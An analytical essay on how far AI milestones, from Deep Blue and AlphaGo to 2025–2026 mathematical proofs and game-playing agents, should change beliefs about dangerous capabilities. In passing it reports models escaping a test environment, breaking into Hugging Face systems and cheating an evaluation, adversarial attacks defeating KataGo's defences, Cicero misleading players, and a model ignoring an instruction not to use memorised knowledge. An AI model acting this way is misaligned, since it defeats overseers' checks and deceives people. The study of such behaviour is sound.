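# Which AI achievements should change beliefs about dangerous capabilities

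## When does an AI achievement count as evidence of danger?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have beaten the best human players at Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and, in 2026, proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Researchers have separately studied whether AI could cause a catastrophe and which skills that would require. When a new result makes the news, people ask whether the danger has come closer. The answer varies a great deal from one result to the next, and how impressive a result looks is a poor guide to it.

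### The capabilities in question

A *dangerous capability* is a skill that could let an AI system, or a person using it, cause harm on a very large scale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political upheaval. It lists nine such capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model knowing what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (escaping its local environment and acquiring the resources to keep running).

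Later lists overlap heavily with that one. The list in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of general-purpose AI, has fourteen entries, including autonomous operation, long-horizon planning, and the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The seven include persuasion and "agentic capabilities", which cover both planning and autonomous action.

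*Autonomy* is the ability to pursue a goal in an open environment without human help, which includes recovering from errors and obtaining whatever the task needs. An open environment is one whose rules nobody has written down in advance, such as the internet or a company. The closest entry on the 2023 list is self-proliferation, in which a model would earn money, use it to buy computing power and run more AI systems.

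*Long-horizon planning* means choosing and revising many dependent steps towards a goal that is days, weeks or months away. Shevlane and colleagues also require that the planning carry over to novel settings and not rely heavily on trial and error. A Go program looks many moves ahead, but it meets neither requirement because it learned to do this through an enormous number of practice games under fixed rules.

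*Persuasion* means changing what people believe or do through communication. Researchers measure it against a control group because some people change their minds even when no one tries to persuade them.

Accounts of catastrophe rely on skills such as planning, autonomy and persuasion because large-scale harm is hard to bring about. Shevlane and colleagues observe that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause it often fail. An operation that lasts for months meets unforeseen obstacles and opponents who adapt, and some of its steps require a person with access to a building, an account or a laboratory. Planning helps a model keep the operation on course, autonomy lets it work without a human at every step, and persuasion can help it recruit people who have the access it needs. The riskiest scenarios therefore combine several capabilities. A user, a hired worker or another AI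 system can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks, so a model with almost no autonomy could still be dangerous when used by a patient and competent group.

### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. They describe an experiment that shows the difference even in a harmless setting. Knowing a model's tendency to answer without the necessary information helped predict its results on tests where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues more generally that capabilities alone are not enough to predict or explain behaviour.

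According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. A mathematical proof or a won game is evidence about capability, but almost never about propensity or deployment. For example, a proof doesn't show whether the system that found it would deceive its operators, or whether anyone will connect it to a power grid.

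Achievements can still matter before the rest is known. Shevlane and colleagues propose the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Incidents occasionally provide evidence on several points at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and taken information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, treats the episode as an early case of dangerous capability and misalignment occurring together.

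The same guide has a useful test for separating impressive skills from dangerous ones. A skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and how much it weakens that constraint depends on what the actor already has. Biology gives an example. In one study, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial in a physical laboratory, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage task. The protocol result is real, and the constraint that held in the laboratory was elsewhere. (The laboratory trial is weak evidence about models released since.)

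### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous capability is near. "Near" needs a checkable meaning, for instance that within two years an AI system will be able to run a month-long operation on the open internet without human help. Then an achievement arrives. Probability theory has an exact rule for the new belief, and it is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

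new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the achievement if the capability is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if the capability is not near. A belief held with 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9.

In an invented example, a high score on a demanding examination has a probability of 0.9 if the capability is near and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, and the belief that the capability is near rises from 10% to about 14%. A model keeping a small business running for half a year with no human help has a probability of 0.5 if the capability is near and 0.05 if it is not. That ratio is 10, so the same starting odds become 10 to 9, and the belief rises to about 53%. Discussions of AI news often miss that the achievement more likely to occur if the capability is near can still be the weaker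 evidence. The examination score counts for much less because it would probably have occurred even if the capability were not near.

The same arithmetic shows why an achievement that people already expected should hardly change their beliefs. Before the examination, the overall probability of a high score was 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63. Seeing an event can multiply a belief by at most one divided by the probability the person had given the event. A result this person thought 63% likely could therefore raise a 10% belief to at most about 16%. If they had thought it 90% likely, the limit would be about 11%.

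An unexpected failure can also change beliefs substantially. If the model had done badly in the examination, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, and the belief would have dropped from 10% to under 3%. To judge which results are worth waiting for, forecasters combine the possible shifts with their probabilities to estimate the value of information.

However, an achievement can be surprising without being evidence of danger. If it was equally improbable in both worlds, its ratio is 1 and it should not change the belief.

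The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, shows how people can disagree about this in good faith. In July, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Before the contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had separated the outcomes that would generate hype from those that would show something new, and stressed how high the baseline already was. Epoch AI's follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), argued that the medals were mostly of the first sort. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that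 one of its models had solved a problem rated 30. The exam had no problems between the range AI had already covered and one far beyond it, so the results could not show much about AI's progress either way.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* takes the opposite view, arguing that prediction markets had not expected the result and that people need to update their models of the future. The two positions can be reconciled, because how much a person should update depends on what that person expected. Someone who had followed the spring's results closely had already made most of the update by July, while someone whose beliefs were a year old still had all of it to make. People therefore have good reason to write down their expectations before a result comes in.

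### Three ways an achievement can inform

An achievement can have a high likelihood ratio only if it has some connection to the dangerous capability. That connection can be the system itself, the method used to train it, or the pace of progress. Which connections are possible depends on the kind of AI. A *specialised system*, such as AlphaGo for the game of Go or AlphaFold for protein structures, is built and trained for a single task. A *general-purpose model*, usually a large language model, handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Developers can turn such a model into an *agent* by giving it tools and letting it act over many steps and see the results as it goes.

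An achievement is the most direct evidence of danger when **the same system already has the dangerous skill**. A general-purpose agent that runs a long research project by itself is displaying some autonomy, and evaluators can test the same agent on other long projects. Achievements by specialised systems are not evidence of autonomy, long-horizon planning or persuasion. AlphaFold, for example, cannot write an email, so there is no reason to test it for fraud. The exception is a specialised system whose one task is itself hazardous. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used language models for genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 that worked. That result is relevant to biological weapons but not to whether an AI could act alone, and the work took expert scientists and extensive laboratory screening.

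An achievement can also show that **the same training method would produce the dangerous skill** if developers pointed it at a different target. A specialised system can provide this evidence, but only if the method doesn't depend on a feature of the original task that the dangerous task lacks. The feature to look for is whether the task is *verifiable*, meaning that its result can be checked easily and reliably, as with a formal proof or code with tests. Training by trial and error works well on verifiable tasks because a computer can grade enormous numbers of attempts. CSIS gives this as one reason why AI has advanced faster in hacking than in other dangerous fields. Feedback on winning political influence or keeping a months-long operation hidden is slow, noisy and expensive to collect, so success on verifiable tasks alone is weaker evidence that a method would produce those skills.

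The mathematical olympiads of 2024 and 2025 make a good comparison. In 2024 two specialised Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems between them. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one with a difficulty rating of 40, harder than anything the language models solved a year later. On difficulty alone, AlphaProof's result was the greater feat. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in remarks quoted in a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, stressed that the 2025 result came from a general-purpose reasoning system, using new techniques that the company meant to put into future models. If that is right, the 2025 medal is better evidence of what later agents would be able to do, since the techniques were on their way into models that also browse, write code and talk to people. Altman had an obvious interest in describing the work that way, but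 the task itself gives his description some support, because the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which Epoch AI notes no program could check automatically.

Finally, an achievement can show that **progress is faster than people thought**. This evidence can come from either kind of AI. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces an announcement by an OpenAI researcher. In 2021, his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's mathematical ability in July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a test of competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Instead, OpenAI announced the IMO gold medal that month. Anyone who underestimated progress in mathematics that badly has reason to expect other capabilities sooner too.

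Evidence about the pace of AI progress bears on many capabilities, but only weakly on each. It shows that a forecaster misjudged the speed of progress, but not which skill will come next. A surprise in mathematics should change beliefs about persuasion only to the extent that the same causes drive progress in both. Whether scores on different tests rise together because of a general capability factor should be measured, not assumed. Evidence about pace also becomes weaker with repetition, because a forecaster who has already corrected for one surprise should be less surprised by the next.

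### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Difficulty for humans is a bad measure of AI achievements, though people tend to rank them that way. Every publicly available model that the testing project MathArena tried failed to solve the easiest problem of the 2025 olympiad, which had a rating of 5. A human sees from a diagram that one line can be removed without changing anything important, which makes the problem easy. The experimental models solved it with paragraphs of algebra. The hardest problem they solved required only doing the obvious thing at each step, which language models were already good at. Bengio and colleagues call this unevenness "jagged", and their examples from early 2026 include systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

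Even a perfect ranking of AI achievements by difficulty would not show how relevant each one is to danger. Ordinary people can easily rent a server under a false name, notice that a plan has failed, or talk a stranger into running an errand. Each of these matters more in explaining how an AI could cause a catastrophe than an olympiad problem that perhaps a few hundred teenagers could solve.

Another mistake is to count several achievements as independent evidence when they share a cause. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if, for someone who already knew whether the capability was near, seeing one achievement would not make the others more likely. Suppose five results each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios gives 7.6, which would raise a 10% belief to 46%. But if all five came from one advance in training, so that the first made the other four nearly certain,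 the combined ratio would stay close to 1.5 and the belief should rise only to about 14%.

Google and OpenAI both reached gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by solving the same five problems, which Harmonic's system for writing formal proofs also solved. The exact match suggests that the results reflect the exam itself, which had five problems that mid-2025 methods could solve and one that they could not. The second and third results make it less likely that a single company was lucky or had exaggerated, but they are not further evidence that AI had gained a new capability.

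The remaining error is to count a success without asking how many attempts failed. In the earlier example, a business had a 0.5 probability of running for half a year if the capability is near and 0.05 if it is not. Those could be the probabilities for a single attempt. If a company makes twenty independent attempts and announces only that one succeeded, the probability of an announcement is almost 1 if the capability is near and 0.64 if it is not. The ratio falls from 10 to about 1.6. A result that would have raised the belief from 10% to 53% now raises it to 15%, about as much as an expected examination score would. Failures can go unreported without any dishonesty, because newspapers and journals rarely cover failed businesses.

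The number of attempts behind a published score often appears only in the details. When MathArena ran publicly available models on the 2025 problems, the best model solved the problem rated 25, but that was its best result in four runs, and each run picked its answer from 32 candidates. Google's and OpenAI's experimental models each made a single submission per problem.

How much the failures matter depends on the danger. Someone searching for a flaw in software can let a model fail a thousand times, because each attempt is easy to check and one success is enough. Failures matter far more when the danger is autonomy, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete a plan of a hundred dependent steps only 37% of the time. Epoch AI thought the real accomplishment of the 2025 medals was the reliability needed to produce five complete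 proofs, each on one try and without a logical gap. For anyone worried about autonomy, that reliability is more relevant than which medal was won.

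## Did game play and protein folding foreshadow what came later?

Older milestones make good test cases because people can now compare what each seemed to show with what happened next. Most of the famous ones before 2022 came from games, and the biggest in science came from protein folding. Some of these systems led to nothing beyond their own task, while the methods behind others reappeared years later in models that write software and run experiments. The results from two programs that predicted the next word of a text foreshadowed the most, though they looked less impressive than the rest.

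### Chess without general intelligence

For decades, many AI researchers believed that playing chess at the highest level would require something like general intelligence. In 1958 three founders of the field, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

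IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It could not play draughts. Chess programs had been getting stronger for years as computers got faster, so a win around that time was likely whether or not general AI was near. The win's likelihood ratio for general AI being near was therefore close to 1. The main belief to revise was that a machine must play chess the way people do.

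### How AlphaGo learned

Go was harder for this approach because a player has far more legal moves and nobody could write a good formula for who was ahead. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. When the Fan Hui result came out, the forecast probability on the prediction site Metaculus that a program would beat a professional jumped from 30% to 90%. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, the world number one, in May 2017. *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* (Tsang, 2017) called the achievement large but only a small step towards general AI.

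The method is easiest to see in AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned without any human games. A single neural network looks at a board, gives a probability for each possible move, and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, focusing on the lines that the network rates highly. This search usually finds a better move than the network would choose on its own. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the game results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero, announced that December, applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network for each game.

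This was an advance on Deep Blue because the programmers no longer had to supply the knowledge. AlphaGo could also produce ideas that people had missed. In the second game against Lee, it played what is now known as Move 37, which went against centuries of accepted practice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the move as evidence that training on rewards can discover new knowledge, not just recombine what humans already know.

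But AlphaGo's training method needs a perfect simulator and a clear final score. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argued that Go belongs to the easiest category of AI problem because nothing is hidden or random, the rules are fully known, and games take little compute to simulate and are easy to score. Its only real difficulty is the number of possible moves. Running a month-long operation on the internet has almost none of these properties, so AlphaGo was weak evidence that the same training would soon produce autonomy.

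### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

During AlphaGo's match with Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) considered in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* whether a game against a superhuman machine might look even to human observers until the machine won. He later added a note saying that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the piece. A system that plays excellently on average can still make terrible mistakes, and later experiments showed how serious they can be.

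In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play with tree search. They trained adversarial programs against a fixed copy of KataGo, so the programs learned to beat it and little else about Go. One tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, another learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Both adversarial programs lose to human amateurs.

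KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others, and trained new adversaries against each. Of the win rates below, Wang and colleagues measured those against the 2022 program, and Tseng and colleagues measured the rest.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
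|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Early pass | 99.9% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | Ring | 97.3% |
| 2022 | 10 million | Ring | 72% |
| December 2023, with ring positions in training | 512 | Luring KataGo into giving up two stones | 91% |
| May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | New form of ring | 81% |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often didn't detect the danger until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, and ring attacks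 still worked. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that trains only against its own style of play has little incentive to explore strange positions.

An AI that outplans ordinary opponents may still lose to someone who has studied its weaknesses, which is good news for people trying to prevent a catastrophe. However, the attackers here could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy of their target, and a company under attack by an unknown AI would not have that advantage. The results are more worrying for safety training, because Tseng and colleagues' defences worked well against the attacks used in training but failed against new ones, even in a game with simple rules and a superhuman player. A developer who has trained a model to resist every known attack therefore has little assurance that it will resist a new one.

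### Longer games, hidden information and negotiation

DeepMind and OpenAI next moved to video games in which players cannot see everything and must act in real time. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, in two straight games. Each player's program made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute match. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which players build economies and armies, and ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

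The game-playing programs made an impressive number of decisions, but their planning horizons were short, so they were less of a step towards long-horizon planning in the real world than they seemed at the time. OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 program for intermediate gains such as gold, and in a 2018 version a reward five minutes away counted for half as much as an immediate one. The final version had also practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, and it could not have run a business.

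AlphaStar's training foreshadowed later AI better than AlphaGo Zero's did. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, which by itself made it better than 84% of players, and then improved it through competition between many versions of the program. Today's language models also learn first from human examples and then from rewards.

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, appeared to come closest to the dangerous capabilities. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A planning program used the board and the conversation to predict the other players' moves and choose Cicero's. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have damaged Cicero's position. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished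 in the top 10% of people who had played more than once.

That result did not measure persuasion, because a player can win at Diplomacy through better tactics, and Meta had no control group to show how much the messages changed what people did. Researchers who studied about two dozen further games in 2024 concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and was poor at persuasion and deception. It did sometimes mislead players, as when it agreed with one player to attack another and then promised to protect the player it had agreed to attack. Cicero was therefore some evidence that developers could combine language with planning, but very little evidence that AI could talk people into things they would otherwise refuse.

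### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. It looks up related proteins in other species because positions that change together over evolution are often close together in the folded protein. A neural network uses this information to predict the coordinates of the atoms and estimate how accurate the prediction is. DeepMind trained it on shapes that scientists had already worked out in laboratories.

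In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100 by how much of the protein is close to its true position, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory methods. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, whereas the best score two years earlier had been just under 60. Many biologists said that it had largely solved a 50-year-old problem, and predicting the shape of a single protein has since become routine.

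AlphaFold 2 was a large surprise about biology and about how much a neural network could learn from existing data, but it wasn't evidence that AI could pursue goals or act on its own. It takes an input, produces an output and stops. It doesn't choose between courses of action, observe the results of what it has done, or benefit from predicting one shape over another. It could have worked equally well if autonomous AI had been fifty years away.

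A biological design tool can help a dangerous person without having any goals of its own, so whether such tools increase the risk of misuse is a separate question. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known hazardous proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of them. Updated software then caught most of them. In 2026 general-purpose models began to operate such tools. In June the AI company Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, using protein design software without human assistance, matched or beat skilled operators, and that nine of 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. The model also beat specialised protein models at predicting a property of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic now redirects most biology and chemistry requests made to the public version, Fable 5, to a weaker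 model. These results concern design on a computer, and someone still has to make the designs work in a laboratory, but they weaken the assumption that only experts can use these tools.

### The less spectacular results that foreshadowed more

In February 2019, two months before its Dota victory, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a passable story and answer some questions about a passage, but its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-3, published in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger. It could often attempt a task after seeing a few examples, without further training. It got all two-digit sums right, about 80% of three-digit sums, and only about a quarter of four-digit ones.

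GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, although nobody had trained it to add. It was worse at this than a pocket calculator, and the results were modest compared with beating the world's best Go player. But the same network could also translate, answer trivia questions and write simple code, and OpenAI's comparison of eight model sizes showed that larger models were generally better. This was evidence that one training method could produce many skills at once, and that developers could improve the results by spending more. Developers later turned the successors of these models into general agents by giving them tools, which would not have worked with a successor of AlphaFold 2.

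Many people missed this at the time. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) says that around ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, dismissing language models was still more common than taking them seriously.

The choice looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used one network for about 600 tasks, including games, conversation and moving a robot arm, but it led to much less than GPT-3 did. GPT-3 had breadth, a clear trend of improvement with size, and an almost unlimited supply of training text. Someone looking for early signs in 2020 would have had to give all three more weight than the quality of any single answer.

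### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether AlphaGo Zero was evidence for "foom". This was their name for one AI project improving so rapidly that it overtook the rest of the world, and they had been debating since 2008 whether it might happen.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo was evidence against Hanson's view that AI progress would be slow and spread across many companies. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge of Go and became stronger as a result, in three days of self-play. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's and did not depend on parts from many specialised companies, as he understood Hanson's view to require. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a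 professional to being far better than all of them, without an AI improving itself. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that Hanson's view should have made even this narrow case unlikely.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, powerful tool of a kind computer science had often produced. Programs had long been superhuman at sorting lists, for example, without coming close to general intelligence. He thought a system as broadly capable as a person would need a very complex combination of tools, so finding one more was almost no evidence that such a system was near. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had answered earlier claims about Go by arguing that most innovation comes in many small steps and that big jumps are rare.

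Yudkowsky was right that simple designs could achieve a lot. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later noted that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple standard design and a lot of computing power to beat more specialised programs. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks badly wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic described a week of genomics research that Mythos 5 did largely on its own, with only high-level human input, and AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics the same year.

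Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether one project would leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky had pointed to DeepMind's apparent lead in 2017, but other groups soon built similar programs. KataGo, largely the work of one developer, overtook two of them in 2019 using a small fraction of the computing power of its later versions. Several companies now have comparable general-purpose models, as the matching olympiad medals of 2025 illustrated. Human knowledge also mattered more than AlphaGo Zero suggested, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

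*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013, and puts Hanson slightly ahead. It credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before computer copies of human brains, and with rejecting a project to type in common-sense knowledge by hand. It credits Hanson with expecting AI designs to converge, improvements to spread between projects, and computing power to matter greatly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is more critical of Hanson, because his expectation that brain copies would come first made much of his position less relevant.

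AlphaGo Zero should therefore have changed Hanson's beliefs more than it did, though about a narrower claim than foom. It was good evidence that a simple learning method with enough computing power could overtake decades of specialised work, but weak evidence that one laboratory would keep such a method to itself.

### What carried over from games

AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota, used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI used OpenAI Five's algorithm to train a robot hand in 2018, and later to train ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers. Since 2024, reinforcement learning has been central to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

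The Chinese company DeepSeek published details of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek gave a language model mathematics and coding problems, let it write out long attempts, and rewarded the attempts when a program confirmed that the final answer was correct. One version received no worked examples of reasoning beforehand. During training, its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

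DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's and gave up on it. Text allows far more possible continuations than a Go board, and the company could not train a good enough network to judge half-finished reasoning. The model also had no opponent, so its training was not self-play. Like AlphaGo, though, it learned from results that a computer can check. AlphaProof, the specialised system from the 2024 mathematical olympiad, was closer to AlphaGo because it applied AlphaZero's method to formal proofs.

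Game programs had also played better when they spent more computation on each move. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, much of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer.

In 2017, a careful observer could have treated Go as evidence that AI would one day become superhuman at other verifiable tasks. That inference has held up well in mathematics and programming. Progress in those fields did require a model that, unlike AlphaGo, had enough general knowledge to make some correct attempts at the start. Without any successes, reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward.

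### Language models in long video games

General-purpose models now play games they weren't built to play, which makes their results more relevant to autonomy than AlphaStar's were. In 2025 Anthropic streamed its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model attempting a Pokémon game, a role-playing game that takes a person about 25 hours. The model failed even with an overlay to help it make sense of the screen, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids.

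The blogger qingze repeated the opening stage that July and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. It kept useful notes, including a rule about ledges that it had learned by bumping into one. But its written reasoning showed that it also remembered the game. Despite an instruction not to rely on memory, it noted where to go and whom to talk to for one errand 141 turns before the game gave it the item involved. Finishing the game still took persistence and recovery from errors, but Fable 5 had already read part of the plan, and it would have no walkthrough to draw on for a new criminal operation or a new business.

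In other runs, the model had different kinds of help. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (Tom's Hardware) reports a hobbyist's run from September 2026, in which the model finished the puzzle game using 3,336 tool calls. The game paused whenever the model was thinking. In October, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) described the same model clearing the starting area of an online role-playing game in 40 minutes without dying. The model read data from the game's server instead of viewing the screen.

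Measuring how fast a model plays reveals weaknesses that are missed by checking only whether it finishes the game. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) asked models to finish nine games, or stages of them, as quickly as possible. In another Pokémon game, the human record for reaching the first badge is about 40,000 frames (single screen images). Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000, GPT-5.6 took 283,000 and Grok 4.6 took 477,000. These are no longer the strongest models, so the gap may have narrowed.

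The most telling result for long-horizon planning came from a simple platform game. Fujinuma and colleagues gave some runs a slow but working route and 200 rounds to improve it, and none of the seven models shortened it by more than 12%. When six of the models started with no route, five found one about four to five times faster than their own improved versions. These five models could plan well, but having a mediocre plan that already worked kept them from looking for a better one.

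## What do the mathematical proofs of 2025 and 2026 reveal about autonomy?

In 2026 AI systems moved from olympiad problems to questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic described some of this work as autonomous, meaning that a model found or wrote the mathematics with little human help. The kind of autonomy that matters for catastrophes requires much more, and a theorem alone is hardly evidence of it. How people and models divided the work is better evidence, and this varied greatly from one result to the next.

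### From checking every step to checking the answer

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimisation method from 1983 always settles on the best value. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. A simplified case took him about 12 hours over three days, and the full result took a few more days. ChatGPT contributed ideas, but Ryu did the work that requires autonomy, which was catching the errors and deciding what to try next.

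Models soon needed less human help. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI answer ten research questions, and the models solved more than half. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes limited supervision, in which staff sometimes suggested that a model retry a strategy.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture on its own. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed the largest possible number grows barely faster than *n*. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof used algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had not expected to matter for this question.

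OpenAI (2026) stressed that this was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics, built into a program for searching through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem. OpenAI tested it on a collection of Erdős's problems, and outside mathematicians checked the result. People supplied a precise question and judged the answer, and the model did the rest. That is real independence, but on a task that required only reasoning and writing.

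Some models still needed extra instructions from their users. In July, ChatGPT proved another conjecture, about 50 years old, after its users told it to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* thought most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort.

### Ten thousand agents and their managers

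The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

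According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff began work on September 1, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and some easier questions, with separate groups of agents trying each official version of the Navier–Stokes problem. About 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, the equivalent problem for a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), in around 50 hours.

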